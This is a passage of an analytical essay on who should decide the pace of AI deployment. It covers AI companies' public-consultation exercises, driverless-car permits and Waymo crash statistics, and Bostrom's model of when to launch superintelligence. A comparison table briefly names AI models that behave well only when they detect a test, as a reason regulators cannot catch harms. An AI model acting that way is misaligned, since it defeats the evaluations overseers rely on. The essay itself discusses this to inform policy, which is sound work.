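OpenAI's next exercise concerned its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible replies to each prompt, and explained the ranking.

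OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time, and disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This agreement is limited evidence of support for the Model Spec, because participants never reviewed the document and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how its model interpreted the rules.

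Staff and AI tools turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and an internal review accepted some of them. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, describes one accepted change, a clarification that models may write political content for a broad audience regardless of the politician or party it concerns. It also lists two ideas that OpenAI did not adopt despite considerable support: political messages tailored to particular people or groups, and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI's own post mentions targeted political persuasion and erotica as subjects on which participants had judged replies without considering the wider risks.

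The project probably took more than six months. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that it had been running pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and it published the results on August 27.

The fourth exercise involved more discussion. In November 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people from nationally representative samples of the United States and India to consider AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Cohere, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in the initiative. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the method, Deliberative Polling, in which participants read balanced briefings, question experts and talk in small groups. CIP, the Center for Democracy and Technology and several academics checked the briefings.

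Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. In discussion, they were open to the riskier uses if the agents protected privacy or asked for approval before acting. A quick poll might have recorded only the caution. The lab did not name any product that a company had changed as a result. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the findings underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already the company's priorities.

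### What stayed off the agenda

None of the four exercises asked people when a company should release a system or whether it should build one at all.

| Exercise | What people could comment on | Time | Known change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | Rules for model behaviour | 14 weeks for the teams' work | None |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Rules for a chatbot | About five months from published results to Claude 3 | One principle in Claude's constitution |
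| OpenAI survey, 2025 | Which replies were best | Probably more than six months | Some wording in the Model Spec |
| Stanford forum, 2025 | How people should develop and use AI agents | Sessions in November 2025 | None |

OpenAI limited its grants to questions about model behaviour because it could run A/B tests on different versions of a model. In the same announcement, however, it wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". In the Anthropic exercise, CIP removed statements about product capabilities and one that would have kept AI from people with criminal records. It would probably also have removed a proposal to delay the chatbot. The Stanford forum came closest to addressing a decision about deployment, because participants discussed which tasks people should hand over to agents.

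No company was bound to apply the results of its consultation to its products. Anthropic used the public constitution to train an experimental model, but only after researchers had rewritten the public's statements and chosen the cut-off for including them. OpenAI could reject any proposal from its 2025 survey during internal review, and it said it would be less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules. On Ovadya and colleagues' scale of shared authority, all the companies' consultations rank one level above the company deciding alone.

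### Legitimacy without control?

Critics of such exercises worry about "participation-washing", in which a company uses the language of public empowerment to win acceptance for what it already wanted to do. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) judges participation by a ladder that Sherry Arnstein proposed in 1969. On the lowest rungs, the authorities educate or manipulate people into supporting a decision. On the middle rungs, they consult people but can ignore the answers, which Arnstein called tokenism. On the highest rungs, people share the decision or make it themselves. Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that real control would probably include the power to refuse a system, which organisers seldom offer. All four exercises belong on the ladder's middle rungs.

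The companies can reply that they never promised more. OpenAI called its grants a complement to government regulation, not a substitute. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says that public feedback has led to many changes, but also that a broad group of OpenAI staff approves the final text. Anthropic published its data and code, along with the judgement calls it thought it might have got wrong.

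This openness makes it harder to accuse the companies of deceiving people, but it does not give the public more control. A better argument for OpenAI keeping the final say is that someone who ranks replies one at a time may see nothing wrong with a persuasive political message and not consider what would happen if a campaign sent a different version to every voter. That is a good reason not to make quick rankings binding, but OpenAI could also have explained the risk to participants and asked them again. By its own account, it did not check its final proposals with them.

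If OwnYourAI's summary is right, OpenAI was more cautious than many participants about both political messages and erotica, so greater public control would not always have meant slower or stricter decisions. Following a public recommendation that cost a company revenue or delayed a product would be stronger evidence of shared power, but none of the known changes did either.

### The case against more participation

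Some sceptics doubt that companies should try to share these decisions with the public. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that participation takes resources, which leads to injustices, and that it overlaps with the work of existing institutions. He also considers it "morally myopic", meaning that it creates oversights and moral problems of its own.

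Himmelreich argues, in Maas and Moreno Inglés's account, that public participation is expensive and slow and can lead to less well-informed decisions. He thinks these drawbacks are justified when people need a say because a system coerces them, affects their lives pervasively or draws them into a scheme of cooperation, but that AI does none of these things by itself. If a court uses an algorithm to help set a sentence, for example, the coercion comes from the court, which the law already governs. He would therefore make government agencies and executive bodies more democratic instead of adding public participation to AI design.

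Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation is costly and that not everyone should take part in every decision. But they argue that AI does coerce people in a broader sense, because medicine, finance and the courts now depend on it and nobody can opt out. They also doubt that anyone can separate AI's effects from society's. For instance, developers who choose a definition of fairness for a lending system affect which groups get loans. Maas and Moreno Inglés want representative groups of affected people to have real power over such choices. *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* similarly warns against dismissing the idea too early, and describes eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions.

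The reply about coercion only partly succeeds. People cannot opt out of the electricity grid either, but they control it mainly through legislatures and regulators, not through panels that power companies convene. If AI is becoming part of society's basic structure, that may be a reason to adopt Himmelreich's remedy. Unlike a company panel, a legislature has members whom voters can remove, and a company cannot cancel it.

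His claim that participation is redundant depends on existing institutions acting in time. The permit process in Memphis came too late, and Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. Company consultations are not redundant where no public body is acting, but they are a poor replacement for action by the public body responsible.

Consulting people is inexpensive for a large AI company. OpenAI's ten grants totaled $1 million for at least 5,000 participants, which is at most $200 of grant money per participant, including the cost of developing the tools. The time a consultation takes is a more serious problem when competitors are releasing new models every few months.

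### Does deliberation have to be slow?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Its 2023 grant teams had 98 days for their work, and the company took almost three more months to publish what it had learned. At that speed, a consultation that began when GPT-6 Astra came out would have ended after OpenAI had replaced that model. The Model Spec also changes quickly. OpenAI usually writes it to describe how models should behave now or up to three months ahead, so some rules may be out of date before a six-month consultation about them ends.

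However, deliberation need not take up most of that time. Suppose an organiser spends six weeks recruiting a panel, four preparing briefings, one holding the discussions and three analysing them, and the company then takes six weeks to respond. The process lasts 20 weeks, but the participants deliberate for only one of them. A standing panel, recruited in advance, would save the first six weeks. If AI tools also cut the analysis to one week and the company had to respond within two, the whole process would take eight weeks. A company that began it while still training a model might not have to delay the release.

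A standing citizens' assembly would also suit a subject on which opinions change quickly. In the 2023 experiments, an average of 85% of participants supported a clause saying that policies should be updated regularly as new issues arose and AI improved. But people who serve for years learn so much about AI that they no longer think like the public they represent, and lobbyists have time to get to know them. Replacing part of the assembly every few months would reduce both problems, though the new members would need training.

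AI can make it much cheaper to consult people. Anthropic used an AI interviewer in a study of 81,000 Claude users, far more than human staff could easily have interviewed. However, people interviewed separately cannot hear and answer one another. Stanford's forum held small-group discussions on an AI-assisted online platform, a format closer to what a standing assembly would need.

AI is less reliable at working out what people meant. In its 2025 survey, OpenAI compared an automated method of proposing rule changes with one led by a researcher. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. A company also has a conflict of interest if its own model summarises what the public thinks of it. A final vote would let participants correct a misleading summary. One of the 2023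 grant teams found that people still trusted an AI-assisted process when it included steps without AI, such as a final vote or experts choosing among clauses that AI had drafted.

Even a fast panel would not solve the problem of competition, because a delay by one company would not bind its rivals. A panel shared by several companies would avoid this, and competitors have already consulted the same group of people through the Stanford forum. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the forum's six companies, and rivals that agreed to follow a panel's advice on release dates could break antitrust law. A government would therefore probably need to set up any shared panel on the pace of frontier AI and require every leading developer to follow its decisions.

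## Driverless cars and the cost of waiting

Governments already set the pace of one AI technology, the driverless car, by issuing permits that they can restrict or withdraw. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, and delaying driverless cars may lead to deaths they could have prevented. Crash records make it possible to estimate how many.

### RAND's two futures

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled 500 possible futures for American roads. They wanted to know whether regulators should admit driverless cars that are only slightly safer than people or wait until the cars are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures:

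| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars are nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | By 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths, or more than 10,000 a year on average. Early release saved more lives than waiting in all 500 futures over the long term, and in most of them over the near term.

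In the *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), users supply their own assumptions about how quickly driverless cars spread and improve, how much extra driving they cause, whether owners can upgrade them, and how safe ordinary cars become. The model calculates how many people would die under those assumptions but does not forecast the assumptions themselves.

The result depends heavily on how the driving software improves. Kalra and Groves assumed that it improves with experience on real roads, so keeping the cars off the market also slows the improvement that regulators are waiting for. Their main report, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), found that waiting could roughly match early release only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which they thought implausible.

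The record of Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, counts somewhat against that judgement. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers between 2021 and 2024. They covered only about 50 million driverless miles in that time, while Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. Waymo therefore made large safety gains without mass adoption, though it needed public roads to learn on. Those gains also came from parts of a few cities, whereas RAND modelled cars for the whole country.

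Kalra warned that early release could also do harm, because a backlash after a crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, could halt the industry. Over the same distance, a car that is 90% safer than a human driver prevents nine times as many deaths as one that is 10% safer. A backlash that delayed the safer cars by one year would therefore cancel nine years of gains from the less safe ones. Kalra concluded that the best time to release the cars was probably somewhere between the two extremes. Her husband was then president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle start-up, but RAND states that neither he nor his employers influenced the report.

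### How Waymo compares with human drivers

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. They were involved in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

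The company makes the comparison in four steps:

1. It counts its own crashes from the reports that federal regulators require, including any crash in which someone allegedly suffered an injury, whoever was at fault.
2. It takes police records of crashes involving human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways, and divides them by the miles those vehicles drove.
3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.
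4. It raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people do not report about 32% of them to the police.

This gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Without the fourth step, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74%, so the adjustment explains little of the gap.

The choice of which human drivers to compare against may matter more. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, but a driverless taxi often replaces a paid driver, who may be safer. Waymo notes that no public data would allow a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

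The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one from October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The Waymo stopped in the right-hand lane, and more than two minutes later an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck. The truck crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

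Independent researchers broadly agree with Waymo about injuries but are less certain about the size of the benefit in each city. The IIHS team read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged that people would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but that figure is for injury crashes, so the two do not contradict each other. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have had roughly two such crashes over that distance, too few to support any conclusion.

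Understanding AI examined 78 more recent Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Most of Waymo's possible mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. After one car ran over a teenager's foot in Arizona, for example, it stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes. This review relied on Waymo's descriptions of the crashes, and the IIHS study relied on mileage figures that Waymo publishes but other companies do not. IIHS warns that federal data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

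### Too few miles to judge deaths

Nobody can yet show from crash data that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have about a 5% chance of causing none. A fleet therefore has to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers.

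Waymo has driven almost that far, but its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. The human death rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so this one counts too. By the same method, a fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles.

A fleet with a death rate close to that of human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before its rate could be measured to within 20%. Waymo would need more than 40 years to drive that far at its pace in the first half of 2026. The national death rate for human drivers is also only a rough standard for taxis on city streets, because it includes driving on freeways and country roads. Waymo's cars probably cause fewer deaths than human drivers, given their low rate of serious injuries, but how many fewer is unknown.

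### San Francisco's objections and the Cruise accident

In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to deploy driverless cars and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge fares. On August 10, 2023, the commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, run paid services throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city's transport agencies wanted a slower expansion. San Francisco's fire department had recorded 55 cases that year in which driverless cars interfered with emergency crews. At the hearing, some disability advocates supported the companies, while taxi drivers opposed them. Residents and city officials commented before the decision, but the city could not block it because the state regulates the cars.

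A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. On October 2 a human driver struck a woman and threw her in front of another Cruise car. It braked, but she ended up underneath it. The car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, saying that Cruise's cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise lost both its deployment and driverless testing permits, according to a California State Assembly paper. It stopped its driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

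The August vote probably did not cause the accident, since Cruise's driverless cars were already on the city's streets and the company had cut its fleet by October. The city had mostly complained about cars blocking traffic and emergency crews. Still, those complaints were evidence that the cars handled unusual situations badly, and the commission could have required a fix before allowing expansion.

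Before the vote, activists had disabled cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and in February 2024 a crowd in Chinatown set fire to an empty Waymo. But many other people kept using the service, and by November 2025 Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News. The backlash Kalra had feared ended Cruise's business but did not stop the industry, partly because the DMV could suspend Cruise's permits without suspending Waymo's.

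### The 2026 freeway ban

California used the same power more narrowly in November 2026. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV had already required corrective measures, but concluded that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). On November 11, the DMV changed Waymo's permit to exclude freeways.

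Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone incident caused no collisions or injuries, but it also paused its freeway service elsewhere. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company could still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To regain its freeway permission, it has to show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. This was the second time that year that Waymo had halted freeway rides in the state (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

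The DMV acted within six days of the construction-zone incident, before anyone was hurt. Any harm from the ban is hard to estimate because Waymo and IIHS both left freeways out of their comparisons. The 82% reduction in injury crashes therefore doesn't measure how safely the cars drive on freeways.

### What a year of waiting costs

Some states have held driverless vehicles back for longer. California itself did not allow driverless heavy trucks until April 2026, and FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* attributes the delay partly to organised labour. New York's traffic law requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel, so Waymo tested in New York City with a specialist in the driver's seat. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow limited commercial driverless taxi service outside the city, but withdrew the plan in February because it lacked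 support in the legislature. Taxi drivers' groups had opposed it to protect their members' livelihoods.

Suppose that, without a delay, New York would have a Waymo service as large as Austin's. Waymo says its cars had driven 10.7 million miles in Austin by the end of 2025. Six months later the total was 21.1 million, a pace of about 21 million miles a year. At the average rates for all of Waymo's cities, human drivers would have 79 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars would have 14. Waiting a year would therefore mean 65 more injury crashes, about four of them causing serious injury or death.

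That estimate assumes every driverless mile replaces a mile driven by a person. But taxis drive empty between fares, and some passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home. If a third of the miles replaced no human driving, the fleet would replace only 14 million human-driven miles but would still have 14 crashes.

| Assumptions | Extra injury crashes from a year's wait |
|---|---|
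| All miles replace human driving | 65 |
| All miles replace human driving, without the adjustment for unreported crashes | 40 |
| Two-thirds of miles replace human driving | 39 |
| Two-thirds replace human driving, without the adjustment | 22 |

The benefit would disappear only if fewer than about 18% of the miles replaced human driving. New York's snow adds more uncertainty, since the cities in Waymo's comparison get little of it. A new service would also start smaller than Austin's. But a year's delay postpones all of its later growth, so people eventually lose a year of benefits at whatever size the service would have reached.

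Far fewer lives are at stake here than RAND's totals might suggest. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about one death every four years over this mileage, so even a perfect fleet of this size could not prevent more than that. RAND's estimate of hundreds of thousands of lives saved depends on driverless cars taking over most of the country's driving. A state that delays a few taxis gives up a small safety benefit each year, but a much larger one if the delay also keeps the technology from spreading or improving.

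### Who gains and who pays

Pedestrians and cyclists benefit from driverless cars without riding in them. Waymo calculates that its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. But unlike passengers, who choose to get in, people on the street take part in the experiment without agreeing to it, as the woman injured in San Francisco did.

People who cannot drive because of blindness, age or illness may gain the most from each trip, but only if they can afford the fare and use the vehicle. A driverless taxi has nobody to help a passenger with a wheelchair or guide someone to the door. A regulator that cites these people's needs to justify fast approval should check whether they use the service.

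Paid drivers bear the most obvious loss. If a full-time driver covers 35,000 miles a year, a fleet that drives 21 million does the work of 600 people. If New York kept the cars out to protect those jobs, it would have one extra injury crash a year for every 9 jobs on the highest estimate above, or for every 27 on the lowest. Voters could reasonably disagree about whether that is worthwhile. The state could instead allow the cars and compensate the drivers, but a fee of 10 cents a mile would raise only $3,500 a year for each driver. Paying each one $35,000 would take a fee of $1 a mile, which passengers might pay through higher fares.

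The safety gains also depend on where the cars drive, and districts without service get none. Waymo's figures imply about six fewer injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.4 fewer in Phoenix, mainly because human drivers crash more often on the San Francisco streets that Waymo uses. A company will tend to choose areas with many paying customers, which may not have the most dangerous streets. Regulators could require it to serve some of those streets in return for permission to expand.

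### Why revocable permits suit cars

California permits driverless cars in stages. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and can then apply to deploy its cars. Under the rules approved in April 2026, it must drive ordinary cars 50,000 miles in each testing phase and heavy vehicles 500,000 (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

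Driving 50,000 miles can reveal gross incompetence but cannot show that a car is safer than a person. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, drivers would average 0.19 injury crashes over that distance, so most would have none. The best evidence comes after deployment, so regulators need to be able to change a permit later. Emergency officials can order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies that don't comply may have their permits restricted or suspended.

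This arrangement works because people can correct most mistakes before they spread. Several of the conditions that make that possible fail for other AI systems:

| Condition | Driverless taxis | AI systems for which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Errors become visible quickly | Crashes leave witnesses, recordings and mandatory reports | Harm builds up over years, or a model behaves well only when it detects a test |
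| Each error does limited damage | Most crashes injure a few people at most | A single failure could help someone start a pandemic |
| Regulators can limit use | They can restrict a company to certain roads or cities | Anyone can run a downloaded model anywhere |
| Withdrawal stops further harm | The company can take its cars off the road | Copies of a model remain in use |

Even driverless cars do not meet these conditions perfectly. Suspending a permit does not help people already injured, and the Cruise case shows that regulators depend on companies to report honestly. Cars that share software can also fail together. Understanding AI describes how robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan in April 2026, some on freeways, apparently causing several crashes. A city that relied on one company for most of its taxis would find it harder to suspend that company's permit.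 Regulators could reduce these risks by capping each company's fleet until it has shown that its cars stop safely during an outage, and by requiring every company to publish its mileage.

RAND's argument for improving a technology through use does not apply to a system whose first serious error could be catastrophic and irreversible, because the lessons from that error would come too late to undo the damage.

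## Bostrom's calculation of when to build superintelligence

A mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone, which is a reason to wait until the technology is safe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026), a philosopher known for his work on threats to humanity's survival, argues that people now alive also have a strong reason not to wait too long. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a superintelligence with the right goals might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He compares building it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

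Bostrom tries to find the launch date for superintelligence that would be best for people alive today. He counts only the length and quality of their lives, not the lives of people who might be born later, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. This is surprising because he stressed in earlier work how many people could live in the distant future.

### Forty years or 1,400

In the simplest model, the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

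If the probability of failure is *x*, launching gives each person an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If *x* is 90%, for example, launching gives an expected 140 years.

Few people would take that gamble, because they would almost certainly die immediately. Bostrom acknowledges that most people would refuse even a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. The 97% figure is the risk at which building superintelligence would stop raising life expectancy, and a sensible person would not accept a risk that high.

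### What a year's wait has to achieve

A more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later, when safety research has reduced the risk. About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 0.75% of the world's population each year. Suppose that a successful launch would end these deaths, and that a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone. The expected share of people who survive a launch today is then 80%. After a year's wait, only 99.25% of them would still be alive to benefit, so waiting would raise the expected number of survivors only if it cut the risk to below 19.4% (1 − 0.80/0.9925), a reduction of more than about 0.6 of a percentage point.

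If a year of research cut the risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, waiting that year would save more than 100 million people on average. But waiting becomes harder to justify as the risk falls. Once the risk is down to 1%, a year of research would have to remove three-quarters of it to make the wait worthwhile.

Bostrom's own model makes waiting look worse than this. It assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, a rate chosen to give an average of 40 more years of life. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, waiting is then worthwhile only while the risk is falling by more than 1.9 percentage points a year. Real death rates are much lower than 2.5% at first and rise as people age, so the model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the best wait in the model is eight months. With a constant death rate of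 0.75%, it would be more than ten years. The true answer is somewhere between the two, because the people now alive will face higher death rates as they age.

### Safety progress, patience and quality of life

Bostrom gives a formula for the best wait:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching now, *r* is the rate at which research reduces that risk, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If research removes a share *g* of the risk each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*). When the formula gives a negative number, launching now is best.

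| Risk if launched now | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

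The best wait is longest when the starting risk is high and safety research is slow but useful. Fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress often makes it pointless because people die of other causes faster than the risk falls.

Bostrom then adds three complications. Discounting, or caring less about years further in the future, makes a 1,400-year life less valuable and so weakens the case for hurrying. A better quality of life after the launch strengthens the case for hurrying. Risk aversion, meaning that each additional year of life matters less than the one before, favours caution. The next table adds these complications one at a time, assuming that research removes 10% of the risk each year.

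| Assumptions | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest timing model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Discount future years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also make life twice as good after the launch | None | 6.7 years |
| Also add moderate risk aversion | About 1 year | 8.5 years |

Even an infinitely good future would not justify launching immediately at every level of risk. With the same discount rate and safety progress, waiting is better whenever the risk is above 34%, because the chance of reaching that future rises faster than deaths and discounting reduce its expected value. The general pattern is more reliable than any particular date, since a modest change in one assumption can move the best launch date by years.

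### Fast development and a short pause

The calculations so far assume that safety research always advances at the same rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have a system that could become superintelligent, because they can examine it, test it under restrictions and use it to help with the research. Progress would then slow, because the easiest discoveries would come first. In his scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few weeks or months, 25% for about a year, 5% or 10% for several years, and 2% after that.

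In the simplest timing model, waiting is worthwhile during the first stage if the risk is above 2%. The threshold rises to 8% in the second stage, 19% or 32% in the third (depending on whether research reduces the risk by 10% or 5% a year) and 54% in the fourth. Suppose a system has a 20% risk when it first becomes available, and the risk falls to 13% over a four-month first stage and then to 10% over a one-year second stage. Developers should then launch after 16 months, because waiting longer would reduce the risk too slowly to justify the deaths that would occur in the meantime.

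This is why the paper often favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If earlier research reduces the risk by 5% a year, a year of it would lower a 20% risk only to 19%. A limited delay improves safety more when it comes near the end of development.

He also considers tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of killing everyone. Developers can launch sooner after a series of passes and wait longer after failures, which is better than fixing a date in advance. But one pass is weak evidence of safety, because a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. If its risk stayed the same, it would pass five tests in a row about a third of the time.

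The pause also has to be possible, and race models suggest that a developer with close rivals will find it hard to stop. Bostrom thinks the least risky kind of pause is one in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. Government bans could last longer but might push development into military programmes or less cooperative countries. They could also become permanent, or let computing power accumulate so that progress would be dangerously fast once it resumed. He therefore says that his calculations alone do not support any particular policy.

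### Who can afford to wait

The best date for the average person is not the best date for everyone. For example, an older person might have a 10% chance of dying in the next year, and a young adult a 0.1% chance. Both would face a 20% risk from a launch today, or 18% from a launch in a year.

| | Older person | Young adult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving a launch now | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of living another year and surviving a launch then | 73.8% | 81.9% |
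| Fall in risk needed to make a year's wait worthwhile | 8.9 points | 0.08 points |

Delaying superintelligence can help some people and hurt others. Bostrom concludes that old and sick people should generally prefer an earlier launch if they consider only their own interests. So should people who are poor or miserable, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

Some ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, and Bostrom thinks this would make the best launch date earlier. People in the poorest countries can expect to die sooner than people in the richest. The gap in remaining life expectancy among people alive today is smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, because poor countries have younger populations, but it does not disappear.

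The opposite conclusion follows if 70 years is a full life and further years add little. Young people would then have the strongest claim to protection, because an early launch could stop them from reaching 70. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable now because old age often brings illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence could prevent. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

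Many older people would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake, so Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. That is plausible for relatives who are alive, but a grandmother may also care about great-grandchildren who have not been born.

### Killing 97% to help 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore as good as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the remaining 3% very long lives. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous. Anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should consider the 97% chance of extinction even worse, since it would probably leave no survivors to have children.

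Bostrom has replied that the model shows only that building superintelligence raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. A random selection would also leave people with extremely unequal lives, even though their chances were equal beforehand.

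The first reply is fair, but the problem remains in the more elaborate models at lower levels of risk. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes 5% of it a year, the best choice in the simplest timing model is to wait almost nine years and then launch with a 32% chance of killing everyone. The second reply is less convincing, because particular people would decide to launch superintelligence and expose everyone else to the danger.

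### People who have not been born

If future people count, extinction destroys far more than the remaining years of those now alive. Bostrom cites his own 2003 paper, which found that on this view even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

Even a little concern for later generations greatly changes the result. In the example with a 50% starting risk and 5% annual progress, the wait of almost nine years gives people an average of 774 more years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait almost 22 years, by which time the risk would be 16% instead of 32%.

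Bostrom says that he does not necessarily endorse the person-affecting view, but thinks it may be part of a sound ethical position and so is worth examining separately. He also argues, correctly, that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people in the distant future. But someone can care less about future people and still care whether any exist.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the paper's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He worries that politicians and AI executives will remember the case for speed, while Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one point of view. Bostrom states the restriction in the paper's subtitle and explains it early on. But he presents the surgery analogy without that qualification, even though a failed operation kills only the patient and not the rest of humanity.

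### Would it end ageing?

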